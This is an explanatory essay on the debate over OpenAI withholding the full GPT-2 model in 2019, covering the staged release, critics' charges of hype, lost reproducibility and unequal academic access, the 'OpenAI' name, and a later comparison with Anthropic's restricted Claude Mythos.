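# Criticism of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019

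## What OpenAI withheld and why it broke with custom

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text and can therefore write text. OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions, citing the risk of misuse. OpenAI withheld the largest version, the full model, until November. Machine-learning researchers were used to downloading each other's work, and many objected. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Shevlane knew of no earlier attempt to change how the field shares its work because of risks to society.

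### The model and its weights

Training starts with a network of simple calculating units. The program reads a stretch of text, guesses the next word, and adjusts the strength of the connections between the units according to how good the guess was. It repeats this a very large number of times. The final connection strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and they hold everything the model has learned. Shevlane explains that publishing a model in practice means uploading some code that defines the network's structure and a very long list of these numbers.

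Anyone who has the model's weights can run it on their own machines, where its maker cannot monitor its use. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of texts to suit one purpose. Someone who has only the paper must replicate the model, which means gathering the data and paying for the computing to train an equivalent one independently.

Prediction turns into writing by repetition. The model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), the program picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text x, made up of the pieces s₁ to sₙ, as a product:

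p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is one guess about the next piece, given everything that came before it.

The full model has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages, which it found by following links on the forum site Reddit that had earned at least three points of approval from users. GPT-2 differed from its predecessor, GPT, mainly in scale, with more than ten times as many parameters and more than ten times as much training text.

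The scores that Radford and colleagues report for GPT-2's four sizes show how much scale mattered. One test, LAMBADA, requires a program to supply the last word of a passage. The smallest version, which OpenAI released, got 46% right, and the full model, which it withheld, got 63%. The previous record was 59%.

The model's writing drew more attention than its benchmark scores. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story as a news report and invented a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz to explain the discovery. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked its samples by hand, and getting a good one took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as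 fires burning under water.

### What came out on 14 February 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in the blog post *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which described what it was releasing and what it was withholding. It published the technical paper, the weights of the smallest version, and the sampling code, which is used to generate text from a trained model. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the dataset and the training code.

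Accounts differ slightly on the last item. Shevlane says the online repository held "some of the code necessary for training". The two accounts are probably compatible, since code that runs a model has to define its network, and training needs that definition too. Either way, an outsider who wanted the full model had to collect a comparable dataset, write or adapt the missing code, and pay for the computing.

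OpenAI first reported that the three smaller versions of GPT-2 had 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It later corrected the counts to 124, 355 and 774 million, without changing the models. In its notes to the repository, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, OpenAI attributes the earlier counts to an error.

### The custom of open release

Machine learning had a custom of openness that most industries lack, and the large company laboratories mostly followed it. Researchers publish short papers at conferences and put their code on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can download it. Shevlane compares the code to a biologist's lab notebook because it lets other people repeat the experiment. When repeating it would take weeks of computing and thousands of dollars, the field generally expects researchers to upload the trained model as well, so that others can check that it performs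 as the paper claims and can build on it. Open release means putting weights, code and, where possible, training data online for anyone to download. Many critics in 2019 called it "open source".

Google had done this three months earlier with BERT, a language model that set records on a range of tests. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) announced the release of the source code, the code for training from scratch and a number of trained models. It said that anyone could now turn BERT into a first-rate question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of Google's specialised cloud processors, or in a few hours on a single graphics chip. Devlin and Chang also expected that most researchers who used BERT would never need to train their own from scratch. The practical case for publishing weights is that one laboratory pays for the expensive training and everyone else can build on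 the result.

BERT is an imperfect precedent, though. It learns by filling in blanks, using the words on both sides, and it was clearly weaker than GPT-2 at producing text. There was little worry that people would use BERT to produce a flood of fake articles, so we can't infer from its release what Google would have done with a model that wrote well.

The custom also had many exceptions. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that about 40% of authors at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, said they had supplied code when they first submitted their papers. The conference's new policy expected code only for accepted papers, and did not require it even then. Authors from industry often waited until their paper was accepted before supplying code. Shevlane adds that researchers at Google and Facebook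 used in-house datasets that they did not share.

So OpenAI broke an expectation, not a rule. Other companies had held things back before, but OpenAI's reason was new. The usual objections to sharing that Pineau and colleagues list include private data, proprietary software and the cost of computing, but not possible harm to the public. Jeremy Howard was a co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning and publishes free software for it. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, he called the decision unusual because the field is ordinarily "extremely open" with its trained models.

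### OpenAI's reasons

In the announcement OpenAI listed four ways in which people might misuse a model like GPT-2:

- to generate misleading news articles
- to impersonate others online
- to automate the production of abusive or faked posts for social media
- to automate the production of spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money

People were already doing all of these things, by hand or with cruder tools. OpenAI argued that language models, together with earlier work on artificial images, audio and video, were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. It also listed benefits, including writing assistants and better translation. Its case for withholding the model in February 2019 rested on predictions of misuse, and the post contains no estimate of how likely any of the four misuses was and no experiment on whether readers would believe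 the model's false news.

OpenAI had given some notice in its 2018 Charter, where it said it was publishing most of its research for now but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It repeated the line in the GPT-2 announcement and suggested that the model might be an early case of such concerns.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It was more confident that AI researchers would eventually have to work out their publication norms, meaning a field's shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had been debating theirs for years. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers were able to reproduce the results and publish them, but said that withholding would limit how many organisations could do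 so at first and give the field more time for discussion. Because OpenAI claimed only to be delaying others, the criticism that the decision was futile should be judged by whether it achieved that delay.

*AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), published in The Independent, used a phrase that has been associated with GPT-2 ever since. The words "too dangerous to release" do not appear in OpenAI's post, which cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The headline has some basis, since OpenAI did withhold the model because of what people might do with it. But it presents the danger as certain, whereas OpenAI described withholding the model as a precaution that might be mistaken.

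OpenAI staff explained their motives more fully in interviews with Shevlane. A senior staff member, called "Cameron" in the thesis, recalled colleagues asking in 2018 whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some people advised against any release before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was in an airport generating false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good they had become. A group of academics and OpenAI staff had already asked, in the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, whether researchers should sometimes delay or forgo publication for security reasons, but they left the question open.

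Two of the motives went beyond GPT-2 itself. Cameron said the decision was partly symbolic. Because progress was fast, Cameron argued, the field had to start changing its norms early, "when it will seem like a big joke", to be ready when the change mattered. OpenAI's staff also wanted to try to frame the debate before others did. In January 2019 Google researchers had written about a related system and named generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application, and the staff concluded that others were about to raise the subject.

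These recollections were given after the event by people with a stake in how it looks. Still, they are not especially flattering, and they make the decision easier to understand. If OpenAI wanted to set an example, withholding GPT-2 could be worthwhile even if the model was not very dangerous, but other people had to notice.

### From February to November

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy in public again after six months, and gave no timetable for release. An early version of the notes to its repository said that it had released just the smallest model "for now", which allowed for later releases without promising any. In May OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release", which means publishing a family of models from smallest to largest and watching the effects of each before releasing the next. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's stance.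 Critics who wrote in February were therefore objecting to a model withheld indefinitely, and could not have known that the delay would last nine months.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, lists the releases by month. Synced (2019), an AI news site, dates the last release to 5 November.

| Date (2019) | Model released | Published with it |
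|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training dataset, a first analysis of how to detect the model's text |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Updated report, a program for detecting the model's text |

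OpenAI explained each step of the release. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk than the smallest but substantially less than the full one, and that many others could already train something like it. It weighed, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon outsiders might publish a replication, and the evidence of actual use. It also began to share the two largest versions privately with selected partners. In August OpenAI said that it planned to publish the full model in a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason not to.

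By November other groups had released larger language models. OpenAI went ahead with the last stage anyway, partly to help people working on detection and partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The report's timeline does not include the full training dataset, so even the completed release was not fully open.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called the nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but credited it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adjust to each. With seven years of hindsight, Altman largely concedes that the danger was overestimated, but he concedes less about whether it was reasonable to wait in February 2019.

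Critics at the time called the decision unscientific, futile, harmful to academic researchers, a bid for publicity, and a betrayal of the name "OpenAI".

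## The charges of hype and of betraying the name "OpenAI"

Critics suspected almost at once that OpenAI wanted publicity. The day after the announcement, Howard reported that academics who work on language had mostly reacted badly. They claimed that GPT-2 was nothing special and didn't belong in the news, and that OpenAI was withholding it only to make it look special. Benchmark scores can be used to test whether the model was new, but the motives of OpenAI's staff are harder to establish because the evidence consists of public statements, later interviews and a few emails that came out years afterwards.

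### Lipton's argument

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, set out both complaints at length within days on his blog, *Approximately Correct* (Lipton, 2019). He wrote that language models were already taking over much of the research on processing text. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's BERT had both set records in 2018. That December, a Google team had trained the same kind of network as GPT-2 to write piano music, and the music's coherence over long stretches surprised Lipton. OpenAI had applied "now-standard tools" to a large new dataset. Lipton thought the results good, probably publishable, and "interesting but not surprising". He would have expected similar results within a month or two from any of "tens of equally strong" laboratories.

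Lipton argued that withholding one copy achieves nothing if so many laboratories are about to have the same thing. He thought the decision made sense only if OpenAI's technology was somehow different from everyone else's, and he found no reason in the technical paper to believe it was. He had, however, regarded convincing fake text as a real risk since 2015, when he trained a network to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

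He was more cautious than many about OpenAI's motives. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, had accused OpenAI on Twitter of using the claim of danger as clickbait. She called the decision "Malicious BS" (Vincent 2019, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*). Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and formerly its communications manager, replied that people might use the technology to impersonate others or fabricate news.

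Lipton thought both sides might have "an element of truth". OpenAI's staff often talked about AI falling into the wrong hands, so the model's fake articles might well have worried them. But he also thought OpenAI habitually used its blog to win attention for immature work, often by playing up safety. His example was a finding, covered by the New York Times, that a program trained towards the wrong goal learns behaviour its makers don't want. Lipton found that unsurprising. The big news stories on GPT-2 had appeared at about the same time as OpenAI's own post, and he thought OpenAI had probably "deliberately orchestrated the media rollout".

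A reader called Kaj objected that OpenAI had already answered the main point by admitting that others could reproduce the model and saying that it wanted to gain time and start a discussion. Lipton replied that "*attempting to address* and *convincingly answering* are not the same thing". He still thought that the publicity was unwarranted, that withholding this model achieved nothing, and that a PR stunt was the wrong way to open a serious conversation about misuse.

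Kaj has the stronger argument on the narrow point. A laboratory can delay others without being special, as long as it is slightly ahead and catching up takes some time or resources. Lipton's estimate of a month or two also proved too short, since Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious user could download a comparable model. The complaint about how OpenAI made the announcement still stands.

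### How new was GPT-2?

Another reader, who directed a health-communication centre at Northwestern University, suggested that Lipton had lost perspective. People outside the field had no idea that programs could write long, coherent passages, so this was news to them. Some insiders were startled too. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University, had worked on programs that generate dialogue, and in late 2016 he had searched their output for a single plausible sentence. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, he wrote that colleagues would not have believed him if he had shown them the unicorn story a day before the announcement and said a machine wrote it.

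Sceptics doubted that GPT-2's test scores showed it was dangerous. Shevlane quotes a researcher who wrote "So it's dangerous now" on Twitter after noting that the model's perplexity on a test called WikiText-103 was 0.8 lower than the previous best.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. It starts from p(x), the probability that the model gives to the whole text, and averages it over the n pieces of the text:

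perplexity = p(x)^(−1/n)

If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, the same as for someone guessing blindly among four words. OpenAI published these scores with the announcement:

| Test | Measure | GPT-2 | Previous record | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 17.48 | 18.3 | Unknown |
| WikiText-2 | Perplexity | 18.34 | 39.14 | Unknown |
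| LAMBADA | Perplexity | 8.6 | 99 | About 1–2 |
| LAMBADA | Accuracy | 63.24% | 59.23% | Over 95% |

GPT-2's improvement on WikiText-103 is under 5%, with the typical probability given to the right word rising from about 5.5% to 5.7%. On LAMBADA, that probability rose from about 1% to nearly 12%. People can therefore cite OpenAI's table accurately to call GPT-2 either routine or a leap, depending on which of these benchmarks they choose.

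The tests measure different things. WikiText-103 averages a model's score over every word in a set of Wikipedia articles, and a model can guess most of those words fairly well from the few words before them. LAMBADA scores only the last word of each passage, and its passages were chosen because a reader needs the wider context to guess that word. A model also has to use distant text to write a page that stays on its subject. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), used this difference to argue that the model was a real advance.

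GPT-2's margin also depends on how strong the earlier record was. On WikiText-103, GPT-2 beat Transformer-XL, a strong Google system trained on that collection, without special training (although Zelikman notes that between 2% and 9% of the WikiText data overlapped with OpenAI's). GPT-2 scored about the same on WikiText-2, a smaller collection of the same kind of articles, but more than halved the record there because its rivals had far less text to learn from. The LAMBADA perplexity record of 99 dated from 2016, and no LAMBADA perplexity had been published for Transformer-XL, so the huge gap probably exaggerates GPT-2's lead over its closest competitor. Measured by how often the model's answer is right, the lead shrinks to four percentage points.

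So Lipton was right about the method. Lowe and Zelikman both agreed that OpenAI had contributed no new algorithm, just more data and computing. But Shevlane judges that the quality of the writing was new even though the fundamental methods were not, which fits the scores reasonably well. None of the scores measures whether readers would believe the model's fake news, though, so even the LAMBADA result, which supports the claim that GPT-2 was new, is little evidence of whether it was dangerous.

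### The press briefing

According to The Next Web (2019), OpenAI emailed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, an ordinary arrangement in which they agreed to publish nothing before a set time. Some also got to use the model, including reporters at Axios, according to its article *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2019), or EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model but refused it to academics. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, wrote on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, and concluded, "Yes, they intentionally blew it up."

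OpenAI did consult some specialists. In its announcement, it thanked several outsiders for comments on drafts, including Sam Bowman, who studied language models at New York University. Commenting on drafts did not amount to testing the model, however, and Bowman later criticised the decision in public.

The press coverage was lurid. The Guardian told readers to "Brace for the robot apocalypse", and Wired called GPT-2 a text generator "That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". VentureBeat (2019) reports that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, called the release an irresponsible, fear-mongering PR tactic. Delip Rao, who had worked on fake news detection, told Vincent that OpenAI had "primed" the press with its narrative and that the embargo made the distortion worse. Rao also complained that people had used the words "too dangerous" carelessly, without much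 experiment. The press chose those words, but OpenAI was responsible for the lack of experiments. The EFF likewise complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks and nothing like a rigorous assessment of them.

The EFF also objected to OpenAI calling the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure", which made an improvised decision look like established practice. Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a product keeps it quiet while the manufacturer repairs it, and then publishes. With GPT-2, the flaw was the public's willingness to believe fake news, which no manufacturer could repair, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing.

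Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, responded for the company by asking people "to distinguish what we said from what others said". He told Vincent that OpenAI had warned reporters about the model's failures and hoped they would find more. But he conceded that OpenAI had been talking both about GPT-2 and about the dangers of more capable systems to come, and said "we should have been more precise on that distinction". The Next Web similarly described the email to journalists as half about one model and half about the ethics of releasing models in general. Brundage made this admission within days and under no legal pressure, and it is better evidence of a botched message than anything the critics could infer from the headlines. Even Howard, who told Axios that OpenAI "did the right thing", thought it had communicated badly.

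The briefing shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, but not that it withheld the model to get it. Lowe, who disclosed that he had been an intern there in 2017, explained how that could have worked. News outlets like stories about dangerous AI, and a nonprofit that gets more coverage probably gets more donations. On how anyone could know that this wasn't the main motive, he wrote, "The short answer is: we don't." Lowe found it easy to believe OpenAI was sincere because he knew the people, but that doesn't help readers who don't know them. He also pointed out that OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples, which anyone could check, and had stated how many attempts each of its showpieces took, which would be odd if the aim were purely to impress.

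The jokes also disappointed Lowe. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook, had asked on Twitter whether people should stop making babies, since every new human might spread fake news. Lowe worried that students would copy the mockery without thinking about the underlying question.

### What OpenAI's staff said about their motives

Shevlane's thesis is the closest thing to an inside account, although it concentrates on the research field as a whole and Shevlane did not have free access to OpenAI's internal workings. Between 2019 and 2021, Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with 37 people, usually for about an hour each, and gave most of them pseudonyms. They included members of OpenAI and researchers at universities and other companies. They were not a random sample, because Shevlane met some at conferences and emailed many others, most of whom never replied. Shevlane suspects that those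 who did reply were unusually interested in AI risk.

Shevlane also declares a conflict of interest. In April 2022, after completing the draft but before revising it, Shevlane joined DeepMind, a rival laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Four of the interviewees worked for DeepMind or elsewhere in Alphabet. As a rival's employee, Shevlane had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, but did have a professional interest in whether laboratories should control access to their models.

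"Cameron", the senior staff member who had generated false Brexit stories in an airport, told Shevlane that colleagues became much more alarmed after Cameron posted samples on the office chat system. Cameron had marked which attempt produced each sample so that nobody would judge the model by its luckiest results. Another staff member linked the worry to misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 US elections.

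Alarm was only part of the reason for the decision. "Robin", from the policy team, agreed with Cameron that there was "some symbolism" in it. Cameron expected a hostile reception, and said that the staff "weren't naive about how badly this would pan out". Cameron also expected Google to release a similar system as usual, without drawing attention to the risks, and Shevlane points out that the experiment depended on OpenAI being first. Once another laboratory had released an equivalent model, there would be little point in withholding GPT-2, and OpenAI would have lost its chance to shape the debate.

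The critics were partly right, because OpenAI's staff did want attention. By their own account, they wanted it for an argument about publication norms, not to have GPT-2 admired. Outsiders could hardly tell the difference. Shevlane explains that a laboratory that warns of a dangerous new ability is also claiming to have created it, and researchers earn credit by creating new abilities. Many academics already resented the large laboratories for marketing their papers so effectively, so they took the warning as a boast.

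Cameron was speaking in 2020, after a year of public argument about the decision. The recollections are good evidence that people at OpenAI discussed these considerations, especially where older documents support them, but poor evidence of how much each consideration mattered. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, and the Google post that worried Cameron appeared in January 2019. Few people would tell an interviewer that they had mainly wanted publicity, and readers can't judge what a pseudonymous witness had at stake. The staff's messages from the winter of 2018–19 would be better evidence than more interviews.

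Looking back in a 2024 essay, excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2024), Clark compares predicting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. He concedes that he got the timing wrong but defends the underlying worry. The passage is consistent with both honest forecasting and an attempt to protect his reputation.

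### The name

Critics could mock OpenAI's name without speculating about its motives. One Twitter user proposed that the laboratory call itself "AIGatekeeper". OpenAI's founding announcement of 2015, quoted in Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI*, said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that the world would share in any patents. This encouraged publication but didn't promise it, and it didn't mention trained models. OpenAI published a paper, a blog post and some code for GPT-2, which was arguably consistent with the announcement's wording, though most readers in 2015 surely took the announcement to mean more.

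Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI who later co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, interpreted the name more narrowly. In a 2016 email, which Willison (2024) reproduced when it became public, he wrote that the "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He argued that if AI began to improve very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He still thought that sharing everything was right in the short term, "for recruitment purposes".

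The email shows that, three years before GPT-2, a founder already had a safety argument for becoming less open, so the company did not invent the idea to promote a model. It also supports the charge of betrayal, because this founder privately expected openness to end while OpenAI was using it to attract staff. One founder's email is not a policy, but anyone who joined or admired OpenAI for its openness had some reason to feel misled. That grievance is about OpenAI's conduct in 2015 and 2016, though. By February 2019 the Charter had stated for most of a year that publishing would decline, and Shevlane found no other prominent laboratory making that argument in public at the time.

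On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, which could pay investors a limited return and which the nonprofit would control. The February critics could not have had this in mind, but later critics could point to it as a commercial motive. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the full model, told Shevlane that he had assumed corporate greed and seen "a big entity that's hoarding information". A commercial motive is hard to square with OpenAI's release of the full model for free in November. It fits much better with the handling of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in 2020. OpenAI kept that model on its own computers and sold access to it as the company's first product, although this also allowed it to monitor users and stop misuse.

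OpenAI later disclosed much less about its models. In 2019 it had published GPT-2's size and described its design and training data. Its 98-page report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In a widely shared Twitter thread, *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) took this as the end of any claim to openness. The critics who had feared that GPT-2 would set a pattern were right that OpenAI would become less open. By citing competition alongside safety, OpenAI also made it harder to take the safety reason alone at face value.

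In August 2025 OpenAI moved partly back toward openness by releasing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models since GPT-2 whose weights anyone could download. It did not release their training data.

Openness can also serve a competitive purpose. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it before Stability, known for its openly released image generator, or anyone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from publishing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, quoted in Willison (2026), became public through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit brought by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk. It is damaging because Altman presents giving a model away as a way to hinder competitors. But he was writing about a planned release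 more than three years after the GPT-2 decision, when OpenAI had products to protect. The email is evidence of OpenAI's strategy in 2022, and can't show why the staff withheld a model in February 2019.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

In April 2026 another laboratory, Anthropic, restricted its model Claude Mythos on safety grounds. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations and was still restricting it over cybersecurity concerns in June, when it released a different model to the public. Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei all put their names to the GPT-2 announcement and later helped to found Anthropic.

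On 8 April a user of the technology forum Hacker News reposted a 2019 Slate article under its old headline, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. A commenter asked for a compilation of "classic OpenAI moments", starting with GPT-2 and followed by an early image generator that the company had supposedly found too scary. The commenter was tired of years of overhyping, but said they loved using OpenAI's coding tool. The comment is about OpenAI and doesn't mention Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of what people thought about Mythos.

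The GPT-2 precedent has some force as an argument against restricting Mythos, because people who have heard one false alarm are entitled to ask for better evidence the next time. But GPT-2 could write a plausible news story, and whether Mythos, released seven years later, can break into computer systems is a separate question that tests of Mythos can answer. Clark's defence, that the worry about GPT-2 was sound but came too early, could excuse any false alarm unless the people raising the next one produce such tests.

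## The charges of harm to reproducibility and academic access

Outside researchers could not download the full GPT-2 model for nearly nine months, and critics made three complaints about this. They said that results nobody can check are not yet science, that withholding models harms students and poorly funded researchers the most, and that one prominent laboratory's example could end the field's open culture. Each complaint could be right even if the others are wrong. The evidence is mostly argument rather than measurement, although OpenAI published the terms on which it gave researchers access, and a survey later that year asked researchers what they thought people should share.

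### Checking the results

Soon after the announcement, VentureBeat noted that other researchers could not "fully verify or replicate the results". They could verify some results, since anyone could download the smallest version and compare its scores with those in the technical paper. For the three larger versions, they had to trust OpenAI or train their own. Shevlane puts the computing cost of replicating the full model at about $25,000 to $50,000.

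Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, accepted in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that nobody would doubt OpenAI's figures. He thought OpenAI had earned that trust through its earlier open work. He worried more that less honest laboratories could make grand claims and cite safety as a reason not to prove them.

Many researchers wanted to experiment with the model as well as confirm its scores. "Bellamy", a postdoctoral researcher at an American university, told Shevlane that people understand a model's good and bad uses only after many of them have tried different things with it. "Alexis", a doctoral student at Berkeley, was sceptical of other people's advances "unless I can probe it and test it myself". But he also recognised that by the time open testing shows that people can misuse a model, they already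 have it.

A trained model is both a research result and a working tool. As Shevlane puts it, the best description of the model is the model itself, so scientists ask for the weights as evidence, and a laboratory that publishes them also releases the tool. A laboratory can partly avoid this by letting outsiders enter prompts and read the output without giving them the weights. Outsiders can then check what the model writes, but they can't fine-tune it or study its workings.

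Applied strictly, this criticism would apply to much of the field, because there were already many exceptions to the custom of open release. The harm in GPT-2's case was also temporary, because anyone could test the full model after its release in November 2019.

### Hugh Zhang's essay and Zelikman's reply

Hugh Zhang mainly argued that secrecy is the wrong defence against a model like GPT-2. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs and deepfakes. Destructive technologies do physical harm, and knowing about them protects nobody, so society has to restrict access to them. A laboratory that merely declines to publish its work on such a technology achieves little, because someone else will repeat the discovery within years or even months. Deceptive technologies work on people's beliefs and lose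 most of their power once the public knows what they can do, so Zhang thought the best protection against them was to make them as widely known as possible.

Zhang's example was photo editing. After executing rivals, Stalin had them removed from historical photographs, and Zhang argued that this worked because few people knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let high-school students alter them too. Society survived "relatively unscathed", he wrote, because everyone knows about Photoshop. He expected people to grow equally sceptical of machine-written text.

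Zelikman replied in The Gradient that text is different from pictures because people mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, but use words to tell each other almost everything. He was especially worried about astroturfing, or faking popular support. Fake comments in favour of ending America's net-neutrality rules had been easy to spot because nearly all of them followed the same template, whereas GPT-2 could produce any number of different short comments.

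People who know that some comments are fake still can't tell which ones. Zelikman considered several responses and found problems with all of them. Websites could verify every user, but that would end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, but that would create echo chambers. They could also write longer and more complicated posts, but that would work only until better models learned to do the same.

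Zelikman makes the stronger argument. The Photoshop argument also has a gap, because people can hear about a technology without being able to download it. Zhang answered that open code reaches people who never read a laboratory's blog. He mentioned a popular website of computer-generated faces and a computer-generated portrait that sold at auction for nearly half a million dollars. But newspapers made GPT-2 famous while OpenAI was withholding it. The weakness in Zelikman's argument is that the people he feared most could, as he admitted, train their own model. He expected a version to be online within a few months.

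Hugh Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous. He noted that OpenAI had chosen both the unicorn prompt and the best response to it, and that nonsense is hard to notice in a story about English-speaking unicorns. Even so, the response contradicted itself, giving the unicorns one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. He thought nobody could directly misuse any of the samples OpenAI had shown.

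Zhang later had to publish a correction after Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, pointed out that the essay linked to the wrong page of sample outputs. Zhang acknowledged that the raw samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories" than he had thought, and changed the article. The mistake weakens his case that the model was incoherent, but it also shows why critics wanted access. With the model itself, he could have generated his own samples instead of relying on files that OpenAI had published.

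Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less about what to do than the titles of their pieces suggest. Zhang conceded that a short delay between publishing a paper and releasing the code might be wise for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was that dangerous, he wanted it to commit to a specific, near-term release date. Zelikman opposed a fixed delay because he didn't believe lawmakers and researchers would have dealt with the problem by any given date. But he thought OpenAI should probably share the model with some nonprofit institutions, under contract and for specific research. OpenAI eventually did some of what each man wanted, though it never committed to a date.

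### Students and researchers with few resources

Anandkumar made the argument about unequal access in a live panel debate held by the podcast This Week in Machine Learning & AI. The podcast published the recording on 25 February as *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage represented OpenAI, and the researchers Stephen Merity and Robert Munro also took part.

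According to VentureBeat, Anandkumar called OpenAI's approach counterproductive. She argued that it hurt students, and academics in marginalised communities, who have the least access to resources. She said it would do little to stop malicious groups, because they could work from OpenAI's own paper and blog post. She told Vincent that most academics couldn't afford the computing needed to recreate GPT-2, but any determined or well-funded group could, including a state running a propaganda campaign. In a blog post that Vincent quotes, she accused OpenAI of using its influence to "make ML [machine learning] research more closed and inaccessible".

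Askell and Brundage told the panel that OpenAI was being cautious because it wasn't highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad. They said OpenAI had considered a partnership programme for vetted researchers and companies. Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the downside for researchers, but could never take back a model once it was released.

Anandkumar was right that the decision would not stop a government. Many potential abusers have far less money, though, and the price of training a model might deter a small-time spammer. In November, Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affected people with low or middling skills and resources. Unfortunately, a price high enough to stop a spammer would also stop a student, so withholding the model would burden academics unless OpenAI gave them another way to access it.

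It is hard to say how much the decision hindered academic research. The EFF cited BERT, which had led to a wave of further research less than six months after Google released it. Academics had the smallest GPT-2 from the start, and from May they had a version with about as many parameters as the larger BERT. These were enough for much research on adapting language models, but not for finding out what the full model could do, which was the point in dispute. People outside universities also lost opportunities. In a comment that Zelikman quotes, Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI and broadly defended its decision, said it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built applications or companies with GPT-2.

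### What access researchers got

The EFF proposed that OpenAI at least offer the full model to academic researchers. Its complaint about the missing risk assessment was partly about access, because outsiders could neither study the dangers OpenAI had listed nor look for ways to reduce them. The EFF doubted that any single laboratory could objectively assess the effects of its own work, and it wanted OpenAI to consult a wider group of researchers and policy experts before making such decisions.

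OpenAI's staff thought that AI researchers could answer only some of the questions. "Robin", from the policy team, told Shevlane that they could help a lot with detecting machine-written text. But Robin said that "no-one in the AI community has a clue" how someone might use it to topple governments in East Africa, whereas disinformation experts do. This is a good answer to researchers who treated the model's safety as a purely technical question, but not to the EFF, which had asked for policy experts as well.

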